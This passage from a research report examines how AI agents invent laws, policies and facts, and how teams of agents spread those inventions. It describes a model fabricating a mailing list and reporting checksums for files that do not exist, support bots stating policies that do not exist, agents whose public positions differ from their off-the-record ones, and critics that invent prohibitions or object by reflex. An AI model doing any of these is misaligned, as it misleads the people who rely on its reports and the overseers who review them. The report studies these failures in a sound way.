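Of the 19,815 hallucinated citations from memory, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and the other 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law. Most of the invented laws came from Nemotron 3 Nano and Nano Omni, which answered every question three times while most of the stronger models answered once, so the total reflects those two models more than models in general. The Saudi experiment could not have found invented laws, because each question named the law.

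The near-perfect results of the best models are compatible with Alrajeh's findings, because the two studies tested different models and defined errors differently. The Thai study did not count a real section on the wrong subject as a hallucination, whereas such sections made up much of the problem in the Saudi experiment. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the cited sections with those the court had relied on, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. From memory, the best model scored 0.60. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because strong models tend to cite related sections that the court did not need. But a model that never invents a section can still apply the wrong one, and the hallucination rate does not measure how often that happens.

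Nemotron 3 Super took both tests. It answered 13% of the direct questions on the Saudi law correctly, and its match with the Thai courts' sections was 0.10 from memory. With the search tool, the match rose to 0.44 and its rate of invented sections was 0.0%. It might well have done better on the Saudi law if it could have searched the text.

The Thai benchmark has two gaps that matter for compliance work. Its questions come from decided cases, so there is nearly always a rule to find, and a model rarely has to recognise that none exists. The database also cannot be used to check whether a ministerial regulation is real, so the benchmark excludes citations to such regulations. Regulations at this level often set detailed duties and deadlines, and the Saudi traps about them had the highest fabrication rate.

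Models seem to invent statutes less often than court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in 189 exam answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. Of the 2,575 mentions of laws, 14.8% were false, compared with 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents. These models are old, but the difference plausibly holds for newer ones too, since a few frequently quoted codes cover most of the exam while precedents are scattered over many decisions. Giving the models the relevant statutes reduced the share of false mentions, from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus.

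The choice of model for the compliance role therefore matters a great deal in a team of agents. With the search tool, Nemotron 3 Nano cost about one cent per case and Claude Fable 5.1 about 1.16 dollars, which could tempt a developer whose team handles thousands of cases to choose Nemotron. The tool reduced Nemotron's rate of invented sections to 0.5%. But its answers scored 1.6 out of 10 on the marking scheme of the Thai bar exam, against 7.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, so its legal advice would usually be bad even when the sections it cited were real.

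### Invented company policies

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page explaining that the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund, but the airline refused.

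A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case. In the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. Rivers found that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. The airline had to pay 812.02 dollars, including 650.88 in damages for the difference in fare.

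The ruling does not establish that a language model was involved, although it is often cited in discussions of hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Someone may have written a wrong answer into an older, scripted system. The case still shows what can happen when an automated system tells people they may do something that its owner does not allow.

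A better-documented hallucination occurred in April 2025 at Anysphere, the company behind the programming assistant Cursor. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Cursor was logging customers out when they switched devices. When one customer wrote to support, an AI system called "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist. The email, which eWeek quotes, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

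The news spread on programmers' forums, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Three hours later, according to CX Network, Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy. A bug that affected slow connections seems to have caused the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The company fixed the bug, refunded the customer who had raised the problem, and began to label AI replies to support emails.

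The false policy presented a bug as a rule, so customers had no reason to report the bug if they believed Sam. A support system that explains faults this way can keep a company from learning about them.

A company can be liable for what its own chatbot tells customers, so the airline had to pay Moffatt roughly what the invented policy had promised. A regulator, by contrast, owes nothing to a company that relied on a law its compliance agent made up.

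Both cases involved a single chatbot and its customers. As of 2026, there is no well-documented case of a compliance agent in a working team inventing a rule that the team then followed. The nearest evidence comes from experiments such as Shekkizhar and colleagues' contract negotiation. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen. Customers uncovered both chatbots' mistakes because they received the false rule and had a reason to dispute it. Inside a team, the false rule may appear only in messages between agents, which outsiders never see and the company's staff may not read.

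### Prohibitions and permissions

Whether anyone discovers an invented rule depends partly on whether it forbids or permits something. Suppose the compliance agent had written that Saudi law forbids storing any health data abroad. The company might have rented servers in Saudi Arabia or given up the launch, and no regulator would have told it that this was unnecessary. Obeying an invented prohibition prevents the action that would test it, whereas someone who acts on an invented permission may find that the real rule is different, as Moffatt did when he claimed a refund.

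*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of software development that helps to explain why ordinary checks miss invented prohibitions. An agent revises a program *P* until *E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass, where *E* is an evaluator, *R* is a set of requirements and *M* is a model of the environment. The paper defines hallucination as acting on a false version of *R* or *M*. The written requirements stay the same, but the agent works as if they were different.

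If the agent adds a made-up prohibition to the true requirements *R*, it will look only for programs that satisfy both. Any program it finds will satisfy *R*, so even a perfect evaluator will accept it. The prohibition is discovered only if it makes a required function impossible, or if someone asks why the agent passed over a better solution. An invented permission is easier to detect because it leads the agent to ignore a real restriction in *R*. The program may then violate that restriction, which the evaluator can detect.

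Invented duties fall between these two cases. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, an agent building a simple database decides, without any instruction, that it must delete entries older than thirty days. A test would reveal this only if it looked up an old entry. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding reviewing agents does not remove such risks if all the agents work from the same incomplete documents.

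Sam's rule in the Cursor case was a prohibition, but it lasted only hours because many customers were already using several devices and wanted to continue, and the one company that could say whether the rule existed was easy to reach. These conditions are usually absent when a team of agents plans a product launch. None of the agents loses anything if the launch doesn't happen, and the people who would have used the app never learn of the rule that stopped it.

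Not every invented permission comes to light. Moffatt's did because it gave him a claim against the airline, which had to pay or refuse. A company that stores health data abroad under a made-up exemption may not discover the error until an inspection or a data breach, which could be years away. The chance that acting on a false permission will expose it depends on how closely someone else is watching.

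Public incidents are therefore a poor guide to which kind of invention is more common, and the benchmarks don't settle it either. Alrajeh's traps include both invented restrictions, such as a requirement to keep data in the country, and invented rights, but the results do not compare the two. A company that adjusts its agents only after incidents will mostly hear about false permissions and may respond by telling its compliance agent to refuse whenever it is unsure. This could prevent some serious violations, but it would also encourage the agent to make up prohibitions, which the company would be unlikely to notice.

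## How one agent's invention becomes the whole team's premise

An invented rule does harm only once somebody relies on it. In the fitness app example, that happened in one step, when the manager read the compliance agent's message and signed off. Longer projects have more steps, and an invention usually gets harder to recognise with each one.

### How a claim loses its source

Suppose the fitness app project runs for several weeks. The compliance agent puts its claim about Article 57 in the shared workspace. The researcher summarises the workspace for the manager and shortens the claim to "foreign storage allowed, 30-day notice required". The summary is fair but drops the article number, the easiest clue that the rule was invented. The manager schedules the filing for thirty days before launch. A reviewer compares the schedule with the summary, finds that they agree, and approves the schedule.

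The schedule now depends on Article 57 without mentioning it, so a search for "Article 57" would miss the connection. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or its conclusion would fail without it. The schedule meets the second condition. The reviewer could still have traced the thirty days back to the statute, but no agent in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs made that kind of check.

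Facts can disappear in the same way. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated service company in which five agents handled an outage at a major customer. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" and left out the decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent worked from that note and dropped the hold entirely, and the operations agent updated the work order from engineering's version. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause. All five agents had received the decisive evidence in round five, but they wrote five more reports without changing their account. A single agent in the same scenario did not drift. Several earlier scenarios had failed to produce the effect, so the simulation is weak evidence of how common it is.

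### The 93-person contact list

The best-documented case of a team accepting one agent's invention as fact comes from the AI Village, a project of AI Digest, which tracks what AI agents can do. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory that it writes itself, and they all share a group chat. In May and June 2025, their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. By June, the team consisted of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

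According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 was in charge of finding a venue and had already made up a budget and a phone. It then referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list, although people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version also had three venue contacts, and o3 eventually added some media outlets. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with a summary written by a model, o3 also reported checksums (strings computed from a file's contents) for files that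 weren't there.

Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that every agent spent more than eight hours on the search, and blames sycophantic agreement. Memory probably mattered at least as much. One of the organisers told the agents that a related belief, about lost sign-up responses, was false, and suggested that one of them had hallucinated it and the rest had recorded it. An agent sees the entries in its memory every time it starts work, so a single message in the chat may not be enough to correct them.

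The agents finally accepted that the list had never existed, and 23 people came to the event. The organisers later removed o3 from the Village after months of similar inventions. Tekofsky reports that the newer GPT-5.2 has not shown this failure, and cautions that the Village shows what can happen but does not measure how often it happens.

In another Village episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and reported that the interface was broken. Other agents then began to doubt their own computers.

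Agents can also confirm each other on weak evidence when their conclusion happens to be right. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher posed as the owner of two agents, Doug and Mira, and emailed them that an impostor had taken over the owner's account on Discord, a chat service. Both agents correctly recognised the trick, but they verified this by asking the Discord account, where an impostor would also have answered. One of them praised the other's matching verdict as "good redundancy". Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and trusted the same account, so the second verdict added almost nothing to the first.

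### Experiments that plant a false claim

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a planted claim spreads. The researchers instructed one agent in a team of six to promote a false claim and left the other five to judge it. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a simulated web, where the promoter and any agent it had convinced published supporting articles. They tested 540 invented claims for ten rounds each.

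| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds in a team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

The right-hand column averages results from three team structures: one in which every agent wrote to every other, a tree, and two loosely linked groups. For most models, the structure changed the final rate by only a few percentage points. Testing a model alone did not reliably predict how it would do in a team, since Qwen3-32B rejected every claim on its own but accepted nearly all of them in a team. The experiment was a hard test, however, because the simulated web contained articles supporting each claim and none refuting it.

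Xie and colleagues found that a team's structure can greatly affect how far an error spreads. Using six common frameworks, they planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent adopted the notice, including in some teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. In two frameworks where a manager sits at the centre, they also varied where the error entered. An error planted in the manager reached the whole team. An error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the manager passed it on.

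The two results are compatible. Yu and colleagues' agents all searched the same web, so a claim could bypass the message structure. A careful manager can probably contain a worker's invention, but much less effectively if the team also shares a workspace. The 100% figures may also overstate how readily agents believe a colleague, because the notice was part of their instructions, which models are trained to follow.

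Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))].

The product runs over the colleagues whose text agent *i* reads. β is the chance that one colleague who has adopted the claim passes it on in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it again. For teams in which everyone reads everyone, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so agents rarely gave the claim up. In these teams, an agent that hears the claim from one colleague has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round, and one that hears it from four has an 84% chance (1 − 0.63⁴). Each repetition counts as a fresh attempt, even if all four colleagues got the claim from the same note.

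A false claim can keep misleading a team after the agent that made it has left or gone silent. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave each of five agents part of the evidence about where an object had ended up. When all five were honest, most of the team found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two agents that had seen the last move lied, this fell to 14.2%. In a further test with GPT-5.5, that agent left before the discussion. The other four still found the answer in 77.5% of runs if it had said nothing useful before leaving, but in only about 31% if it had made one false statement. Yu and colleagues silenced their promoter halfway through, in teams of two small models, and acceptance changed by less than one percentage point. Removing o3 from the Village on the second day of the search would probably not have ended the search.

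Corrections worked better when they were specific. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a general reminder to think independently lowered acceptance of a false claim from 84.4% to 79.7%. Articles refuting the claim lowered acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent lowered it to 27.8%.

A compliance agent that invents an article isn't trying to deceive anyone, though, and may be less persuasive than a promoter that repeats its claim every round. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied honest mistakes by giving one of three agents a false passage to read before a debate. They compared the debate with a majority vote among three agents that answered separately, one of which had read the same passage. Debate was never significantly better than the vote, and it was worse on questions of moral judgement. The two agents without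 the passage could outvote the misinformed one, but during a debate it could persuade them. They adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. When most of the agents had read the false passage, debate beat voting by up to 24 percentage points.

### The arithmetic of review

Developers often respond to fabrications by adding reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of fabrications and one objection is enough to stop a citation. If three reviewers err independently, the probability that all three miss a given fabrication is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

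Now suppose the reviewers all run on the same model, and the model fails to catch the same 20% of fabrications whatever its role. Each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest, so each alone still misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%. Together the three miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20.2%.

| Reviewers | Missed by all, independent errors | Missed by all, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
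| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Adding more of these reviewers cannot bring the rate below 20%. Testing them one at a time won't reveal this limit, because each misses 30% whether or not their errors are correlated. A developer has to plant known fabrications and count how many two reviewers both miss.

The shared blind spot also makes additional approvals weaker evidence that a citation is real. Suppose that 10% of the citations sent for review are fabricated and that reviewers never reject a real one. After one approval, 3.2% of the approved citations are fabricated. After three approvals, the share is still 2.2%, but a manager who assumes that reviewers make independent errors would expect 0.3%.

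The benefit of independence depends on rejecting a citation after a single objection. Under majority vote, three independent reviewers let through 21.6% of fabrications, hardly better than the 23.4% for three with the shared blind spot. But acting on every objection also means rejecting more real citations. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of real citations, independently of the others, three reviewers together reject 14% of them.

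### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways agents come to share an error. In conformity bias, agents influence one another as they talk, and some may give up a correct answer. In monoculture collapse, agents built on the same or similar models have the same gaps before they communicate. Keeping reviewers apart prevents conformity but doesn't remove shared gaps.

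Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one set of tests. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, so replacing two weak reviewers with two strong ones may reduce their errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

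The evidence closest to compliance work comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test. Models that got the same question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Disagreement between different models can therefore be a useful signal that someone should look up the law, even though a vote is a poor way to settle the matter.

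*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found shared, confident errors in GPT-4.1 and Claude models too. On six of the 46 questions, all four models tested were wrong. The sample is small, and not all of the overlap was statistically significant.

Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how alike models are when they write freely, because each question offers only a few wrong answers. Two models asked for a precedent would rarely invent the same case. But an invented case can get past a reviewer just by looking plausible, and what looks plausible to one model may well look plausible to another. None of these studies measured how often two reviewers miss the same fabricated citation, so the 20% in the calculation above is only an illustration.

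### When another reviewer helps

Another reviewer helps if it can notice something the other agents can't and objects early enough to change the result. Becker and colleagues tested a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims before the final vote. It changed 2% to 25% of the answers but never improved accuracy, and it made moral judgements worse for two of the three models. The verifier gave its list only after the other agents had stated their solutions, and it had no source that they lacked.

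Yan and colleagues added three observers, who had no evidence of their own, to the team with a liar. When the observers took part in the discussion, majorities for the wrong place fell by 90%, but majorities for the right place also fell. The observers made the team more hesitant but no better informed. This hesitation can still be useful in compliance work if an undecided team has to stop and ask a person who can read the law. It is of little use if the manager has to choose an answer anyway.

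Using a different model as the reviewer is worth trying, but giving the reviewer access to the source matters more. A second agent running the same model as the compliance agent could have rejected Article 57 by opening the statute and counting the articles. Reviewers running different models could still all have approved the launch schedule if they could check it only against the researcher's summary.

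## What makes a disagreement performative

A reviewer that objects to every plan adds nothing, even if it can open the statute. The critic in the fitness app example had to object to something, so its complaint about the sign-up screens gave the manager no reason to trust this plan less than another. The launch would also have gone ahead without the complaint.

An objection is performative, however well written, if it fails either of two tests. It passes the sensitivity test if the agent objects more often to flawed proposals than to sound ones, and it passes the consequence test if removing the objection would change the decision. Pitre and colleagues' label "low-signal contribution", with 186 traces, covers agents that repeat others, abstain or leave an answer blank, but a performative objection can be original and specific.

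### Sensitivity

Suppose that 10 of every 100 plans are flawed. A critic that objects to 90% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones raises 9 justified objections and 81 unjustified ones. A plan it objects to has a 10% chance of being flawed, the same as the manager would have assumed without a critic. A critic that objects to 80% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones raises 8 justified objections and 18 unjustified ones. A plan it objects to has an 8 in 26 chance of being flawed, or about 31%.

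If a critic objects to a share *h* of flawed proposals and a share *f* of sound ones, an objection multiplies the odds that a proposal is flawed by *h*/*f*, and an approval multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*).

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both shares for 12 models that reviewed code for computer chips. Each of 114 specifications came with a correct design and a buggy one, and the reviewer saw one design at a time. The table applies some of these shares to the case where 10% of proposals are flawed.

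| Reviewer | Objects to flawed | Objects to sound | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Chance of a flaw after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented critic | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Invented critic | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 86% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 27% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 16% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 17% | 4.7% |

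GPT-4.1 rarely approves a buggy design, so its approval is strong evidence that a design is sound, but its objection is only weak evidence of a bug. Verdicts from the critic that objects to 90% of all designs, buggy or not, provide no evidence either way.

Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to AI overseers, measures separately how well a critic can tell flawed proposals from sound ones and how readily it objects. The first measure is *d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for the critic that objects to 90% of everything, about 1.7 for the 80/20 critic, and about 1.9 for GPT-4.1. So GPT-4.1 can tell good designs from bad ones but objects on too little evidence. This is easier to fix than a *d*′ of 0, which no change of threshold would improve. When Mahmud had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning before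 giving a verdict, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs.

These rates count verdicts, and a reviewer can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore separately records a "right-reason hit" when an overseer rejects a flawed recommendation and names the criterion that the recommendation violated.

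An objection can also be true without distinguishing one proposal from another. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one system raised 106 flags on 15 clean copies of astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and a panel judged only 2.8% of the flags clearly false. Almost any paper or app has something to criticise. Such remarks can help an author, but a manager can't use their presence alone to decide which papers or apps to stop. The sensitivity test should therefore check whether the critic would still object without the flaw it named. The complaint that the screens were too long was empty if the critic would have made it however short they were. Otherwise it was real, but it was still not evidence about the law.

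To find out whether a critic's disagreement is performative, a developer has to give it a flawed plan and a sound one that is otherwise as similar as possible. Shah, Kakade and Patel did this for answers that cite outdated internet standards in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). They kept the answer the same and moved the date in the question to before the standard was replaced, which made the citation correct. In their pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date in the question, so testing it only on outdated citations would have made it look like an excellent checker.

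Planted flaws can make a critic look better than it is. On the same 42 chip designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 bugs that a program had planted by changing a single operator.

### Consequence

To test whether an objection affects a decision, a developer runs the decision many times with the objection and many times with a neutral message in its place. The repeated runs are needed because agents don't always decide the same way twice. The objection's effect is the approval rate with the neutral message minus the approval rate with the objection.

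Whether removing an objection changes the outcome depends on which decision the developer looks at. The critic's complaint changed the sign-up screens but not the launch. It also depends on what else the manager has read. If two reviewers both report that Article 57 doesn't exist, either report would be enough to stop the launch, so removing only one changes nothing and the developer should remove both. A manager may also consider a serious objection and reject it for good reasons, so an objection is performative only if it could not have changed the decision even with better grounds.

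In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents acting as conference chairs decided whether to accept real papers whose four reviewers had split three to one. In one version, the majority wrote detailed reviews and the lone dissenter wrote a generic one. In the other, the dissenter's review was detailed and the majority's were generic. The chairs made the same decision in both versions in 691 of 711 pairs, so the quality of the dissent almost never mattered. This doesn't prove that the chairs were counting votes, because the majority usually agreed with the conference's actual decision, and the chairs may have reached the same view from the paper.

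The researchers also wrote sets of reviews with tied votes, two detailed against two generic. When the detailed reviews opposed the conference's actual decision, the chairs agreed with them in 51% of cases, compared with 31% when the chairs saw only the paper. So detailed objections can change decisions, but a majority can outweigh them. In a smaller test with one detailed dissenting review, the chairs sided with the generic majority in 28% of cases when it had two reviews and in 62% when it had four.

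An objection that fails the sensitivity test should also have no effect on what the manager does, if the manager knows how often the critic objects. Suppose that a legal check costs 1,000 dollars, always finds a flaw if there is one, and saves 5,000 dollars when it does. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the check saves 500 dollars on average, which is less than it costs. An objection from the 80/20 critic raises that chance to 31%, and the average saving to about 1,540 dollars, so it should lead to a check. Because an objection from the 90/90 critic leaves the chance at 10%, it should change nothing unless the manager mistakes the critic's habit of objecting for a warning.

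### Aumann's theorem and pseudo-disagreement

When two sensible people disagree, one of them often knows something the other doesn't. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a strong version of this idea. If two people start with the same probabilities (common priors) and their current opinions about an event are common knowledge, those opinions must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both opinions, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

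Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Cowen and Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

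The proof uses an average over all the situations that the two people can't rule out together, given what each knows about the other's knowledge. If the probability that the first person assigns to the event is common knowledge, it is the same in every one of these situations, so it must equal the event's average probability across all of them. The same holds for the second person, so the two probabilities are equal.

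The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's probability estimates, 1/2 and 1/3, and still differ because one isn't sure that the other knows. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies further assumptions that the proof needs but that are missing from the theorem's statement, such as common knowledge that both people update their probabilities in the standard way. Aumann also noted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, and that this might count against the assumption of equal priors.

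In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, an undated draft, Konigsberg argues that the theorem does not apply to language models, which show only "pseudo-disagreement" because they have no beliefs and no private information. On this view, models lack beliefs because their answers are samples from a distribution over sequences of text, whereas the theorem is about probabilities that someone assigns to states of the world and revises in light of evidence. They lack private information because two agents with the same prompt have the same information, so if they answer differently, the cause is chance or a difference in how developers built them. Konigsberg concludes that such a disagreement is evidence only about the models, not about the world.

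The premise about beliefs may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Konigsberg points out that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. People still learn the temperature from it. In Mahmud's test, an objection from Claude Haiku 5.5 raises the chance that the design has a bug from 10% to 86%. The reviewer had only the specification and the code, but it compared them. A manager that hasn't compared them learns a lot from the objection, though Aumann's idealised people would learn nothing because they have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know.

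The premise about information holds only for agents that read the same text, and Konigsberg defines pseudo-disagreement for that case. But members of a team often read different documents. In the zoning run described earlier, one agent had excerpts from the ordinance and the lead had none. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes each agent in its experiments by a model, a partial set of evidence and an assigned stance. Two agents may disagree because they hold different evidence, which is the kind Aumann had in mind, or only because a developer assigned them different stances.

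Anthropic tested how well groups of agents use such private information. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, but groups of other models did so in 17% to 36%. A lone objector in such a group may hold the fact that should decide the matter, so dismissing its objection as pseudo-disagreement would be a mistake.

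Konigsberg's argument works best against debates in which a developer tells one agent to argue for a plan and another to argue against it. The disagreement in these debates comes from the instructions, so it would occur however good or bad the plan was.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent has instructions to argue against every plan, and it points out that the Saudi law has no Article 57. The agent always objects, so the fact that it objected is not evidence that the plan is flawed. But if it counted the articles, it would not have made this particular objection to a plan that cited a real article. The objection then depends on whether the flaw exists, and it is not performative as long as the manager can act on it. If the agent calls every article invented and happens to be right this time, the objection is performative, although a manager who looks up the article will still benefit from it.

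The content of forced objections can also be useful in training. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) trains a single model in two roles, one of which disputes the other's answers "even where they appear correct". Removing the content of the objections and the training signal that depended on it eliminated much of the benefit.

Suppose one copy of a model is told to defend the plan and another copy is told to attack it. Their disagreement is certain in advance, so the manager should ignore it and look at what the attacker found. If the attacker produces the text of the statute, the manager has learned something. If it can produce only a warning that legal risks remain, this is weak evidence that the plan is sound, provided that the attacker had access to the statute and usually finds real flaws. The case would be different if the two copies were given different documents, because each would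 then have information the other lacked.

Two samples from the same model can also differ by chance. Randomness doesn't make an objection performative, because a noisy critic can still be sensitive. Suppose each sample objects to 80% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones, independently of the other. If one objects and the other approves, the chance of a flaw stays at 10%. If both object, it rises to 64%. In practice, repeated samples are far from independent. Mahmud drew five verdicts per design from three models, and all five matched in 93% to 94% of cases. Konigsberg accepts that a split between samples can mark a question as difficult, which may be reason enough for the manager to look up the law.

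An agent that objects and then approves without new evidence is harder to classify. Its original objection may have been sensitive, but if the agent drops its objections whenever a colleague pushes back, they can't affect the decision and so fail the consequence test. The withdrawal is also poor evidence that the objection was wrong. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to speak as historical figures and challenged their statements by saying only that many experts disagreed. The models defended true statements just 64.9% of the time.

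Sometimes an agent's approval is performative. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) asked agents for both a public position and an off-the-record one that the other agent would never see. The topics were a promotion, a bill and the submission of a manuscript. The two positions normally differed about 3% of the time. When an agent risked losing something by disagreeing openly, such as a sponsor's support, the positions differed about 40% of the time, though the rate varied widely between models. A manager that reads only the public messages would mistake some of these agents for supporters.

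Finally, a critic may cite an invented rule, for instance by claiming that "Article 61" forbids the launch. Mahmud found reviewers rejecting correct designs over requirements that were not in the specification. Such an objection is a fabricated regulation, and it is also performative if the critic would have invented a rule against even a lawful plan. Even so, it may well stop a launch that should go ahead. If the plan is unlawful for another reason, the critic's verdict is right but its reason is false. The manager should discard the false reason without concluding that the plan is lawful.

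### Feigning and deception

An agent can raise a performative objection without lying or trying to make anyone believe something false. Neither test measures the agent's intent, and a critic can fail both just by following its prompt.

Some false statements by models clearly involve no plan to mislead. In Mahmud's study, Gemma 4 called a design "correct" and then explained in the same answer that the design was buggy. The model had to give its verdict first, so its analysis came too late to change the verdict.

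*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests a careful way to describe harder cases. It treats everything a chatbot says as role-play, so an agent can "deliberately" say something false by playing a character who would. One example is a dishonest car dealer who is meant to deceive one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage. Unlike this dealer, who adapts the falsehood to the buyer, the critic in the fitness app example doesn't adapt its complaint to anyone.

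"Feigning" can still have a testable meaning. An agent feigns an objection if it objects in its assigned role but the same model, given the same documents, approves the plan when asked without the role or off the record. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues made this kind of comparison. The off-the-record answer is also an output, given to a different audience, and they warn against treating it as what the model really believes.

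Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Sturgeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones based on this activity. Prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it said but barely changed how the probes rated the false claims that the figure would have believed. A model told to be a critic might likewise call a plan unlawful while the probes rate that claim as false. But nobody has shown this for critics in agent teams, and the probes may partly track how plausible a statement sounds. Even a clear mismatch would show only that the objection came from the role, not that the model intended to mislead.

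A performative critic's log can still mislead people. If a company shows an auditor fifty objections and fifty resolutions as proof that its agents scrutinise every plan, the auditor may believe it. Whether this is deception depends on what the company knew about its critic.

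## Experiments on how agents object and give way

An objection is unlikely to affect a decision if the agent that raised it soon drops it. Researchers have studied how agents give way mostly through multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's. Most of these experiments measure how agents come to agree, while fewer measure whether their disagreements carried any information, the question the sensitivity test addresses.

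### How a debate works

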